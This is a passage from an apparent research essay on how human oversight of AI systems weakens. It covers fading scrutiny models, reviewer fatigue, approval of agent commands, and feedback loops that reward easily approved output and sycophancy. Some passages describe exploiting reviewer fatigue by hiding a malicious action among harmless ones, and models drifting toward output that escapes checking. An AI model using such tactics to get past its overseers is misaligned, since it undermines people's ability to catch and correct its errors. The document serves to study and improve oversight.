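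One faulty draft in 115 may be tolerable, but low scrutiny becomes a problem when conditions change. Suppose a library update in round 7 more than quadruples the error rate, to 4 per cent. Scrutiny is by then about 0.004, so the overseer catches errors in 0.016 per cent of drafts, down from 0.021 per cent the round before. Each round's scrutiny is $20p$ times the last one, so it grows only while $p$ is above 5 per cent. At 4 per cent it shrinks by a fifth every round, and the error rate stays just under 4 per cent indefinitely.

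If the share of faulty drafts jumped to 10 per cent, checking would return, but slowly. Scrutiny would roughly double each round at first, peak at 79 per cent nine rounds later, and fade again with about 1.3 per cent of drafts still faulty. These are the equations of a simple epidemic, with errors in place of people who can still catch the disease. Scrutiny grows while there are enough errors to sustain it and dies out before it has removed them all, after which any error rate is a stable point.

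This changes if the company never lets scrutiny drop below 0.1, for example by having overseers properly check a random tenth of all drafts. Each round then removes at least 5 per cent of the remaining errors, so the error rate halves about every 14 rounds. The only stable point left is zero errors, and a constant share of fresh data was enough to do much the same in the last section. The jump to 4 per cent is also visible now, because caught errors rise from 0.09 to 0.4 per cent.

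A better inference also prevents the stall. In round 6 the overseer caught errors in 0.0206 per cent of drafts with a scrutiny of 0.0234. Dividing the first number by the second gives the true error rate, 0.88 per cent. If she made this correction every round and set scrutiny to 20 times the result, she would still check less over time, and her scrutiny would be about 0.02 by round 100. But the error rate would be down to about 0.1 per cent and still falling, and if it jumped to 4 per cent, her scrutiny would rise to 0.8 in the next round. Checking less because errors are rarer does no lasting harm in this model. The stall happens because the overseer counts errors nobody looked for as nonexistent.

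### Published models of costly checking

Two recent papers model checking as a burden on the overseer, and both find that less than full checking can be best. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models an AI agent and a human who choose at the same moment. The agent either acts on its own ("play") or defers ("ask"), and the human either lets it go ahead ("trust") or steps in ("oversee"). The human can change what happens only if the agent asks and the human oversees. Both players share one reward, which subtracts a large penalty for every unsafe action and a small one each time the agent asks or the human oversees.

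They prove that if any pair of strategies avoids unsafe actions altogether, the pair that does so with the least oversight is an equilibrium among the safe ones, meaning neither player can save effort by changing strategy alone without letting something unsafe happen. In a test on a small grid, they took an agent that had learned an efficient route and put lava across it in three places. The two players, learning separately, cut violations from about 15 per cent to zero within 2,500 training iterations. Asking and overseeing both fell from around 50 per cent of steps and settled at 28 per cent. With the penalties they chose (0.1 each for asking and overseeing, 50 for a violation), a single intervention is worth it whenever the chance of a violation is above about 0.4 per cent.

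Overseers in this game end up checking less and nothing goes wrong, unlike in the stall above. Overman and Bayati's reward penalizes every unsafe action, whether or not anyone was looking, so the human player also learns from errors it missed, while the overseer in the fading model learns only from errors she caught. Real overseers are somewhere in between, since some missed errors come back as complaints or outages and others never surface. The result is also limited as evidence about retraining on human ratings, because Overman and Bayati keep the underlying agent fixed and, in their more realistic test on 144 tool-use scenarios, a language model plays the human.

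Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, looks at volume. A guard program scores each action that a coding agent proposes and either lets it through or sends it to a human reviewer. The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to some capacity $C$ and then tires, so that reliability after $\ell$ reviews is

$$r(\ell) = \max\big(0.2,\; 1-0.02\cdot\max(0,\,\ell-C)\big).$$

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer's reliability falls to its floor of 20 per cent after 65 reviews. Turan ran this reviewer on 125 labelled actions, many of them chosen to be hard to judge. When the guard sent everything to the reviewer, 57 per cent of the dangerous actions got through. When it sent only the riskiest 64 per cent of actions, 42 per cent of the dangerous ones got through. With a capacity of 50, the figures were 39 per cent under full review and 22 per cent at the best setting. An attacker can exploit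 this effect by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. If the guard sends the reviewer 88 per cent of harmless actions, 50 harmless actions are enough to give the malicious one a 40 per cent chance of approval.

Turan says these are modelling results, not a study of people. The finding that more review can reduce safety follows from the assumed fatigue curve, which nobody has fitted to real reviewers of agent actions. The model also doesn't include retraining. Its reviewer tires with the number of requests, regardless of how many are dangerous. In studies of people, checking can fall because the system has a good record or because reviewers have too many requests, and these causes call for different remedies.

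### Code review when the code comes faster

Code review is one of the few places where one can see how checking changes over years, because software companies keep records of it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. (A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it is merged.) The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

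Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 volume, and by the end about 90 per cent carried the company's label for AI authorship. The number of people reviewing grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, while the share approved without any comment stayed at about half. Among the pull requests that a person reviewed, the share with a comment fell from roughly 44 to 31 per cent.

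The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. This looks like the fixed capacity for careful review that Turan assumes, although one company's averages can't show the shape of the curve.

Growing trust in the AI seems an unlikely explanation for the drop in human review. Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, and after allowing for size, those with the AI label were as likely to get a human review as the others, and since the mandate they have drawn about 9 per cent more comments. If reviewers had relaxed because the AI's work seemed good, they would probably have paid less attention to the labelled changes. The company also decided late in the period to send some pull requests through automated review and approval, so part of the drop was a management choice.

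It is harder to say whether quality suffered. The proportion of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-labelled change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but add that such measures miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. The count of undone changes will also be too low when people check less, because someone has to notice a fault before undoing the change. It is still a better measure than reviewers' approvals, because users and monitoring tools will detect some faults that reviewers let through.

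Human review of public code shows a similar decline. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracks open-source AI research repositories on GitHub, with between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter since the start of 2024. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell for every type of pull request, including those with no trace of AI. Pull requests with traces of AI were a median of 8.1 percentage points less likely to get a human review. That gap disappears after weighting by contributor, which suggests it has more to do with who submits AI-written code than with how reviewers treat it.

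For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and surveyed 2,590 more in July and August 2026. Some questions went only to people who had reviewed code before AI tools started writing it, and a few hundred of them answered each one. Of these, 47 per cent said their reviews were now less thorough than they wanted more often than before, and 19 per cent said this happened less often. Review was more draining than before for 56 per cent, while 24 per cent disagreed, and 42 per cent felt more pressure to review quickly, while 13 per cent felt less.

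The exact percentages don't mean much, because the answers are self-reported and only about 9 per cent of those invited took part. The reasons they gave are informative, though. They cited the number and size of the changes, managers who expect more output, and authors who can't explain their own code. One interviewee said of colleagues that "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

Some reviewers had become more suspicious. Reviewers used to go easier on colleagues with a good record, but one said he now has to read everything as if an intern had written it, because he can't tell how much the author has engaged with the code. Fifty-six per cent said they put more effort than before into making sure a change solves the right problem, while 15 per cent disagreed.

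Reviewers can also change what they check. Newman and colleagues found that 71 per cent of reviewers now concentrate more on design and intent and less on the details of the code. Forty per cent said they met subtly incorrect code more often than before, while 26 per cent said less often. A single number $e$ is therefore too simple for retraining. If reviewers catch most design errors but few errors of detail, their ratings track the quality of the design but hardly that of the details, and retraining can keep improving design while detail stalls.

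### Approving an agent's commands

Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code can ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts.

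This figure alone is very weak evidence of how carefully users check. Anthropic notes that most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, which a perfectly attentive user would approve. If 10 prompts in 1,000 were dangerous, a user who caught every one would approve 99 per cent and a user who read nothing would approve 100 per cent. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reports an earlier Anthropic figure of 93 per cent. A change in the mix of users or commands would explain the rise since then as well as growing carelessness would.

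To tell whether overseers check less, one needs the approval rate for commands known to be dangerous. The website Hyrax reports that in a test by Anthropic, human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent. They blocked about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier caught 89 per cent of the same commands, and its rate did not drop as the session went on.

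If the figures are right, scrutiny in the sense used here fell from 0.17 at the start to 0.05 after about an hour of clicking. That is a large drop, but the starting value may be more striking, because even fresh testers let through five in six dangerous commands, whereas Turan's reviewer starts out perfect. The figures are second-hand, and Anthropic was using them to argue for replacing the prompts with its classifier. Testers in an experiment may also care less than people whose own files are at risk, and sessions with more than 50 prompts may differ from short ones in other ways.

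However, Hyrax also reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposes before starting work, so the same people who click through individual commands do seem to read plans. Focusing on plans seems sensible, because a plan is a single decision with obvious consequences for the next hour, whereas a command is one of dozens. Whether it is also safe depends on how often the commands depart from the plan.

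### Effort and what it catches

All of these data use the effort of checking as a proxy for its result. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured the result directly in *Looks Fine to Me*, where 36 people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in a third of the tasks, contained an error that made the visible tests fail in another third, and contained an error that they missed in the rest. Participants were told that the tests covered only basic functionality.

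Participants found and fixed the hidden error in 28 of 71 cases, which puts scrutiny at about 0.4. They were trying, and in 65 cases they did more than run the compulsory tests. But in 23 of those the extra check was generic, such as rerunning the example they had been given or asking the agent to review its own work. In 40 cases they examined a risk specific to the task, in 35 they produced evidence that exposed the error, and in 30 they understood that evidence.

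In one task, for example, the program had to add up a customer's charges, and the faulty version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing it with a cancelled charge looks like a serious check but doesn't reveal the error, whereas a charge and an equal refund reveal it immediately because the total should be zero.

Participants often couldn't tell when they had failed. In 34 of the 43 cases where the error survived, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. The overseer in the fading model makes the same mistake, concluding that there are no errors because they found none.

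The order of the tasks gives a hint about how scrutiny changes over time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came straight after a task with failing tests, but 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, and a cruder comparison of hidden errors before and after a visible failure found no difference (39 and 40 per cent). Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive, which seems right. If it holds up, one correct task is enough to undo the effect of a warning, a faster decay than in any of the models above.

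A more hopeful finding is that the share of hidden errors that participants fixed rose from 28 per cent in the first half of the experiment to 51 per cent in the second. Between the halves, they saw how well their first three solutions had done. Practice may account for some of the gain, but the participants had also learned how many errors they had missed, which the overseer in the fading model never learns.

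### Complacency and lost skill

Researchers who study pilots and plant operators have worried for decades that people monitor a system less when it has been reliable, which they call *automation complacency*. A related worry is *deskilling*, where people lose the ability to do the work, and therefore to judge it, because the system does it for them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this research to AI agents. It starts from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", which is that the more a system can do, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when the system fails.

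Complacency and deskilling both make an overseer less likely to catch an error, but complacency is easier to reverse because she can restore her effort immediately but not her skill. Scrutiny can be modelled as effort times skill, where skill is the chance that a full-effort check catches an error. In the fading model, scrutiny recovered only if the error rate rose above 5 per cent. If her skill has dropped to 0.6, she catches fewer errors for the same effort, so the error rate has to pass 8.3 per cent before her checking recovers. Even at full effort, she then misses four errors in ten.

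The evidence for complacency with AI agents is mostly indirect. One of the 12 people whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." But people's descriptions of their habits don't measure what they do, and neither the company records nor the surveys separate the effect of an AI's good record from that of a heavy workload.

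The evidence that overseers lose skill is even weaker. In the experiment, beginners fixed 17 per cent of the hidden errors, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced ones 57 per cent, so skill matters for scrutiny. Experience with AI agents made no difference. The experiment compared different people at one time, so it can't show whether anyone's skill declined, though one interviewee said their coding skills were "getting rusty". Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed less connectivity between brain regions, and describe it as initial evidence. That study doesn't show that reviewers lose the ability to spot errors such as race conditions.

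Many programmers also acquire the skill through code review. Newman and colleagues found that 62 per cent of reviewers felt their exchanges with authors had become less of a chance to mentor, while 19 per cent disagreed. Opinion was split on whether review had become less useful for understanding the codebase (43 to 38 per cent). If the mentoring does disappear, the effect on scrutiny would show up years later, when today's juniors review code.

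### When tired approvals become training data

None of the human studies above includes retraining, but Mitchell and colleagues offer an argument about its effect. A tired overseer might quickly approve a plan that an alert one would have examined closely and rejected, perhaps because the explanation reads well. If the developers count that approval as a success and train on it, they reward whatever made approval easy, such as confident summaries, plans that are simple to skim, and fewer interruptions. The new model then produces more of these, which makes careful checking less likely in the next round. This can happen without the developers intending it, as long as they train on approval when they want correct work that someone has examined.

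Mitchell and colleagues present this as a potential loop, and they haven't measured it. The individual steps have very different amounts of support.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Overseers of busy AI systems check less | Company records, surveys and one reported test of command approvals; load explains much of it |
| Unexamined approvals enter training | Some products do train on what users accept; how many acceptances are unexamined is unknown |
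| Training on them favours work that is easy to approve | Follows if the reward model can detect what makes approval easy; argued from sycophancy and similar cases |
| Easier-looking work reduces checking further | Studies of people taking fluent answers or passing tests as signs of correctness |

The third step makes this loop worse than the fading model. Retraining in the fading model ignored the errors that nobody caught, so they stayed at the same level. In this loop, the developers train on approvals of faulty drafts, so a fault that makes a draft look more finished becomes more common. For example, a draft that skips an awkward edge case is shorter and easier to read.

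A small change to the fading model shows what this could do. Let each round of training on unexamined approvals increase the errors by up to 10 per cent, so that

$$p_{t+1} = p_t\,\big(1-0.5\,e_t+0.1\,(1-e_t)\big).$$

The 10 per cent is invented, like the other numbers. The first four rounds look much as before, with the error rate falling to 1 per cent, but then it climbs. It passes its original 10 per cent in round 31 and peaks at about 30 per cent in round 42, after which the number of caught errors grows enough to bring back full checking. That recovery is partly a product of the arithmetic, because scrutiny has been as low as two in a hundred million in the meantime, which with real people means that nobody is checking. The errors would keep growing until a failure outside the ratings, such as an outage, made someone look.

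So the same checking habits can lead to a small constant error rate if training merely ignores unexamined errors, or to a growing one if training rewards them. To investigate which happens in practice, Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether the style of an agent's output changes as its overseers show signs of fatigue. If summaries got more confident and easier to skim just when people were clicking faster, that would be some evidence for the loop.

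They also make a stronger claim, that "oversight degrades the overseer", which goes too far as a statement about every kind of oversight. In the second half of the *Looks Fine to Me* experiment, people did better at finding hidden errors after another round of overseeing the agent, with feedback on how they had done. The harm seems to come from overseeing without finding out what one missed.

### When is it reasonable to check less?

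Nobody can check everything a fast agent produces, or should be expected to. The 12 people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed mostly reduced their checking on purpose. They looked closely at work that mattered, accepted low-stakes output more readily, and checked less when they were short of time or the system had done well before. One thought the issue was discipline, not awareness, but others admitted that they sometimes noticed only afterwards that they had stopped reading.

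Suppose that checking a draft takes ten minutes and a missed error takes five hours to fix. If a check catches every error, checking saves time on average when more than one draft in 30 (3.3 per cent) is faulty. If a missed error takes 50 hours to fix, the threshold falls to 0.33 per cent. The fading model's error rate stalls at 0.87 per cent, so an overseer would be right to skip checks in the first case but not in the second.

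This calculation supports checking less when the stakes are low, since a programmer can usually tell from the request how much harm a mistake would do. The case for checking less when overseers feel confident is much weaker, because the calculation depends on the true error rate and overseers have only an impression of it, formed largely from the errors they caught. In the experiment, that impression was nearly useless, with average confidence above 4 out of 5 in the first half whether or not participants had fixed the hidden error. Overseers have better grounds for checking less if they learn of missed errors through bug reports or an independent audit, or if they know that a mistake is easy to undo.

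A programmer who approves a trivial change without reading it has made sensible use of her own time, but retraining on her approval can harm other people. If the developers treat it as evidence that the change was good, it counts as much as an approval that took half an hour. Most of the harm in the fading model comes from this equal weighting. If the developers could tell which approvals followed a real check, they could treat the others as missing ratings and leave them out. The checked drafts in round 6 would then give the correct error rate of 0.88 per cent, however few of them there were.

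As with the unrated drafts in the last section, this works only if overseers randomly choose some of the drafts they check, rather than choosing them all by stakes or instinct. They also need to know what share of errors a check catches, which the experiment suggests may be well under half.

One way to find out, listed by Mitchell and colleagues, is to plant known errors in the agent's output and count how many the overseers notice. If they notice 10 out of 50, scrutiny is about 0.2, give or take 0.06, so a caught-error rate of 0.1 per cent suggests a true rate of around 0.5 per cent. The planted errors have to be as hard to spot as the real ones. Someone who knows what the model gets wrong could write such errors, but nobody knows how to imitate errors that have not yet been caught.

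## Do overseers take on the model's standards?

If an overseer got her idea of a good draft from the assistant, she can read every line and still give a rating that carries little information about the draft's quality. Checking more carefully doesn't solve this, because she would still be using the wrong standard.

Only some of a model's effects on an attentive overseer last beyond the draft she is judging. Suppose the assistant attaches a note to its logout change, claiming that the change works in every browser. The programmer believes the note and approves a draft that fails in one of them. Her wrong rating goes into the training data, but if the next draft has no such note, she judges it as she did before.

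Now suppose she has worked for a year with the assistant, which has always treated race conditions as rare. She still wants code without them, but she has adopted the assistant's bias and now underestimates how likely they are, even in her colleagues' code. Her criteria may also have changed, so that she now cares whether a function has a long comment at the top, as the assistant's functions do, rather than whether a colleague could follow it at a glance.

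The adopted bias and the changed criteria both carry over to the next round of ratings. Hiding the assistant's notes and confidence scores while people rate would have prevented the mistake about the browsers, but it doesn't remove the bias or the new criteria. The programmer now holds both herself, so she applies them to every draft, whoever wrote it.

### A small bias that grew

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) provides the most detailed evidence on adopted bias, from a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. In the first experiment, 50 people each saw 100 arrays of 12 faces, for half a second per array, and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the arrays were more sad, but participants answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time.

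Glickman and Sharot then trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers. On 300 new arrays, again half of them sad, the network answered "more sad" 65 per cent of the time, so the bias had grown from 3 points to 15. Noise in the answers seems to explain the increase. Participants were right about only 63 per cent of the arrays, and when a network can't predict an answer well from the faces, it makes fewer errors by favouring the more common answer. When the researchers trained it on correct labels and switched 3 per cent of them to "more sad", the bias stayed at 3 points. When they used random labels with the same small bias, the network answered "more sad" for every array.

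Next, 50 new participants judged 150 arrays alone and showed no lean on average (49.9 per cent). They then judged 300 more, this time seeing the network's answer after giving their own, with the chance to change it. They switched in about a third of the cases where the network disagreed. The network's influence also carried over from one array to the next. Over six blocks of trials, the share of "more sad" first answers, given before the network's answer appeared, rose from 51 to 61 per cent. By the end, participants had moved about three quarters of the way from no lean to the network's lean.

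Other groups saw answers from people instead of the network, or got the wrong information about whose answers they were seeing:

| Whose answers participants saw | Whose they thought they were | "More sad" in first block | "More sad" in last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's | An AI's | 50.7% | 61.4% |
| Network's | A person's | 50.5% | 55.3% |
| People's | An AI's | 49.0% | 54.6% |
| People's | A person's | 51.5% on average | No significant change over time |

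The comparison between the top and bottom rows is not entirely clean, because the people whose answers the bottom group saw leaned by only about 5 points, a third as much as the network, so there was less bias to pick up. The third row is more informative because it shows the effect of giving the same human answers an AI label. Those answers moved participants to 54.6 per cent, about as far as the answers themselves leaned. So people learned more from a source when they thought it was an AI, perhaps because they expected an AI to be better at the task. The same effect could apply to overseers of an AI system, who always know they are dealing with an AI.

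### What the participants noticed

In another experiment, 120 people watched dots move for one second and estimated what percentage moved to the right. They worked with three algorithms in turn. One was always correct, one overestimated by 25 points on average, and one made errors of about the same size in both directions. Again, they gave their own estimate before they saw the algorithm's. They overestimated by 0.6 points on average when they worked alone and by 2.7 points with the biased algorithm. The other two algorithms made no significant difference. A further 50 people worked only with the biased algorithm for five blocks, and their error grew by about a point per block. They overestimated by 5 points on average, which is a fifth of the algorithm's own error and a much smaller share than in the experiment with faces.

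Afterwards, participants rated how much each algorithm had influenced them. They rated the accurate one highest and the biased and noisy ones about equally low. But relative to their starting points, the biased algorithm had distorted their estimates as much as the accurate one had improved them. Participants seem to have thought they were discounting both unreliable algorithms, but they weren't discounting the biased one.

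These two experiments measured people's judgements while they were still working with the AI, and a third measured them afterwards. Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, then looked at images of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85 per cent of which showed White men. When they repeated the first task, they chose White men 38 per cent of the time, up from 32 per cent. In a control group that looked at abstract patterns instead, the share went from 28 to 27 per cent. The bias therefore outlasted the images, at least within one session. Glickman and Sharot leave open how long such effects last, which matters when developers collect new ratings months apart.

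### The missing half of the loop

Glickman and Sharot trained a model on human judgements and showed that its answers changed other people's judgements. They did not train another model on the changed judgements, so they did not test the full feedback loop. The people whose answers trained the model also never worked with it.

A rough calculation suggests what the missing step could do. The network turned a lean of 3 points into one of 15, and by the end people had taken on about 11 of those points. If a network trained on their labels exaggerated the lean fivefold again, it would call every array sad. A lean grows from round to round if the factor by which training exaggerates it, multiplied by the share that people take on, is more than one. Here the product is 5 × 0.75, or almost 4. With nearly correct labels, training did not exaggerate the lean at all, so the product would be 0.75 and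 the lean would shrink by a quarter each round. So noisy ratings not only carry less information but also lead the model to exaggerate whatever bias they contain.

The calculation assumes that people would take on the same share of a much larger bias, which is doubtful. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026) describes a hiring experiment in which people mirrored an AI's racial preferences almost exactly when those preferences were moderate, but pushed back when they were extreme. If people generally resist a bias once it is obvious, such a loop might settle near the largest bias they don't notice.

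Marin-Llobet and colleagues also argue that the loop already operates in practice, with biased outputs shaping people's decisions, those decisions entering text and feedback data, and the next model learning from them. This is plausible, but they don't measure the last step. Participants in the hiring experiment had the AI's recommendation in front of them, so they may have deferred to it without changing their own views. The finding that newer models often show more bias than older ones could also have other explanations, such as the models' size.

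The effect on RLHF also depends on whether people score drafts or compare them. Suppose a year with the assistant has made the programmer more generous, and she now gives every draft one point more than before. Her scores out of ten become misleading, but her choice between two drafts stays the same because both gain a point. An adopted bias distorts comparisons only if it favours some options over others, as the preference for White men did among the six faces.

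### How the question shapes the answer

The discussion so far has been about overseers with a standard that the model could change. Several studies suggest that raters often have only a weak standard, or that how they turn it into a rating depends on how they are asked.

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) held the standard fixed by teaching participants how a delivery game awards points. Participants then compared pairs of short routes. When the screen also showed either each route's total points or how far the route fell short of the best possible play, their choices moved towards the measure shown, although nobody had told them to use the numbers.

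Changing only the question had less effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" produced a small shift in the intended direction, with nine people in each group. None of the other rewordings produced a significant shift in its intended direction.

Shaping ratings in this way isn't necessarily harmful. The numbers in the game were correct, and reward functions learned from the choices of people who saw them led to near-optimal play more often than those learned from the control group's choices. An assistant's confidence score appears on screen in much the same way, but it is correct only when the assistant's judgement is correct.

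Beliefs about the model can change ratings too. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, showed some participants a video of a simulated car driving safely and others a video of it crashing into obstacles. Participants then compared pairs of clips of legal driving, one faster and one more cautious. Those who had seen the crashes preferred the cautious clips more often than those who had seen the safe drive. The effect was small, there were 46 people per group, and neither video group differed significantly from a control group that saw no video.

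Dandekar and colleagues argue that raters should consider what the model can do. A shortcut along a cliff is a good route for a perfect driver but not for a clumsy one. Similarly, a programmer who thinks the assistant has become more careful may start to prefer its ambitious rewrites to its small edits. Her ratings then depend on the deployed model even though her standard hasn't changed, and whether they get better or worse depends on whether she is right about the assistant.

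### Do raters know what they preferred?

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how firmly raters hold their preferences. Fifty people compared pairs of AI answers and explained their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected, labelled as their choice. They objected in only 9 per cent of the 200 cases. One participant chose an answer that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus, then praised the rejected answer, which called Lucifer itself a planet, as "specific and accurate".

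This effect, called *choice blindness*, is less serious for RLHF than it sounds. The page showed only one answer, so participants had nothing to compare it with. They also agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance, which suggests that they often had no strong preference. Some awareness of the swaps was present in 40 per cent of participants, though they usually didn't object at the time.

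Ordinary RLHF pipelines don't swap people's choices, but the result still matters if telling people what they prefer changes what they prefer. Wu cites earlier studies in which swapping people's choices between faces carried over into their later choices, and reversing people's stated political attitudes shifted how they intended to vote. Wu did not test whether the swaps affected later ratings of AI answers. An assistant that remembers its users could have a similar effect without deception, for example by adding long comments "as you prefer" after a programmer has accepted them twice.

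In *Position*, a paper on whether RLHF data reflect genuine preferences, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for people who had rated the same thing more than once. One participant had rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Ratings are usually more consistent than this. In one dataset of harmfulness ratings, about 71 per cent of the ratings of equivalent requests differed by no more than 15 points, while 17 per cent differed by more than 30.

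The less consistent raters also rated requests as less harmful, by 13 points on average, and leaving them out changed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency isn't just random noise that averages out. Part of the link between inconsistency and lower ratings may come from the scale, though, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

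If the instructions and the layout of the rating page stay the same from round to round, they bias the ratings in a fixed way, and this bias is part of the stable signal, like raters' preference for long drafts. Random inconsistency weakens every signal. If raters flip one choice in ten at random, a draft that would have won 70 per cent of its comparisons wins 66 per cent. Wu found that flipping a tenth of the labels reduced a reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. When half were flipped, so that the labels carried no information, the reward model tended to score longer answers higher. A retraining loop may therefore acquire a preference from the reward model's own biases even when the ratings contain no signal.

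The deployed model influences raters when it supplies part of what they base their ratings on, such as the alternatives, explanations and confidence scores. Raters who form their opinions on the spot are probably the easiest to influence this way, because they rely on whatever considerations are in front of them, many of which the model selected.

### When the criteria change

People who grade AI outputs often work out what they want while grading. *Criteria drift* is the resulting change in what a grader counts as good. For example, a programmer may have no view about error messages until she has seen forty of the assistant's, and those forty will partly shape the view she forms.

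Losing a standard can do more damage than adopting a bias. A programmer who underestimates how often code fails under load will still give a better rating to a draft that visibly handles load well. If she no longer counts behaviour under load as part of quality, it won't affect her ratings, so her feedback is uninformative about it however carefully she reads.

None of the experiments above tracks one person's criteria over time. The closest concept in Ghafouri and colleagues' paper is *measurement non-invariance*, where people read the same criterion differently. When raters are asked which answer is more helpful, one may look for information, another for emotional support, and a third for something to act on, so they will disagree even though each reading is sensible. One person could also read a criterion differently at two different times, but differences between people don't show that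 a model has changed anyone's reading. The code reviewers who reported concentrating more on design than before may have changed their criteria, or they may just have less time for the details.

The usual checks on raters would probably miss such a change. Ghafouri and colleagues list several signs of a genuine preference, including giving the same answer on another day and when the question is reworded. A rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" passes both tests, and so would a programmer who has taken on all the assistant's standards. She might pass more easily than before, because she now has a firm view on questions where she used to guess.

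Developers could detect a change in criteria by giving overseers pairs of drafts that differ in one feature. If, for example, the programmer chose the version with the long comment in 50 per cent of such pairs last year and 65 per cent this year, her criteria have probably changed. Overseers who don't use the assistant would have to rate the same pairs for comparison, because coding fashions also change for other reasons.

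### Preferring to be agreed with

Raters' preference for agreement is harder to classify. Hopkins, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, summarise an experimental study by Cheng and colleagues in *Science*. Across 11 leading models, AI affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than human respondents did, even when the actions involved deception or breaking the law. Users preferred the affirming answers and trusted them more, but the answers made them less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict.

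People presumably liked agreement long before chatbots. To that extent, the preference is a fixed bias in the stable signal, and a loop that perfectly filtered out the model's influence would still reward flattery. Overseers would be taking on the model's standards only if contact with affirming models made them want more affirmation than before. For example, a programmer might now find a blunt review hostile that she would have accepted two years ago. The summary by Hopkins and colleagues doesn't settle whether that happens.

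The effect on users' judgement matters in any case. An affirming answer makes a user surer that they were right, and they then rate the answer highly, partly because it seems correct. They have misjudged at least that answer. If the programmer asks whether her design is sound and the assistant says yes, she may also become more attached to the design and prefer drafts that follow it, which would affect later ratings too.

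### Learning or absorption?

Overseers may also be learning from a model that knows more than they do. A programmer who learns a safer way of writing database queries from the assistant now has better standards, and her ratings should change to match. This shift towards the model's judgements is not evidence of harm.

The experiments support this reply. In the dots experiment, working with the accurate algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points, even though they gave their estimates before seeing its answer. Error fell by 3.6 points in a separate group that worked only with this algorithm. Glickman and Sharot stress that an accurate AI improves people's judgement, and that it can be perfectly rational to learn from an AI if one has reason to think it is superior. But participants learned from the biased algorithm in the same way, and they were poor at telling how much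 it had influenced them.

Absorption differs from learning in that the overseer takes on the model's standard whether or not it is right. Both make her agree with the model more often, and may well make her more confident and consistent, so these changes don't distinguish them. We can tell them apart by testing the new standard against outcomes that neither she nor the model controls. Glickman and Sharot could do this because they had set the number of dots themselves.

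For the logout change, a suitable outcome to measure is whether users who leave their desks are logged out after ten minutes. Tests that the assistant wrote are a poor substitute, because they may miss the same problems it missed. A count of bug reports is also a poor substitute if the programmer decides which ones are valid.

Even with a good outcome measure, average accuracy can hide a shared bias. In the dots experiment, people's average error was 14.7 points with the biased algorithm, no worse than the 15.0 when they worked alone. Their estimates were so scattered that a two-point shift in one direction barely affected the average error. A reward model fitted to many such ratings would average out much of the scatter but keep the shift, because everyone who worked with the algorithm shifted the same way. Developers therefore need to check whether overseers' errors lean in one direction,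 as well as how large they are.

An overseer's accuracy can also improve while she gets worse at catching the model's mistakes. Suppose again that the assistant labels 90 drafts in 100 correctly, and that the programmer, judging on her own, is right about 80, with her mistakes unrelated to the assistant's. She therefore judges about eight of the assistant's ten mislabelled drafts correctly. A year later she has taken on its standards completely, so although she still examines every draft without looking at the label, she always reaches the same verdict. Her accuracy has risen from 80 to 90 per cent, but she now catches none of the assistant's ten mistakes, just like an overseer who copies its labels.

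The most useful test is therefore how well overseers judge the drafts that the model misjudged. Developers could take a pool of old drafts whose outcomes are known, split it at random, and have the same overseers judge one half before they start working with the assistant and the other half a year later. If they catch at least as many of the model's mistakes as before, any standards they took from it have not weakened their ability to correct it. If they catch fewer, they have absorbed some of its errors, even if they have become more accurate overall.

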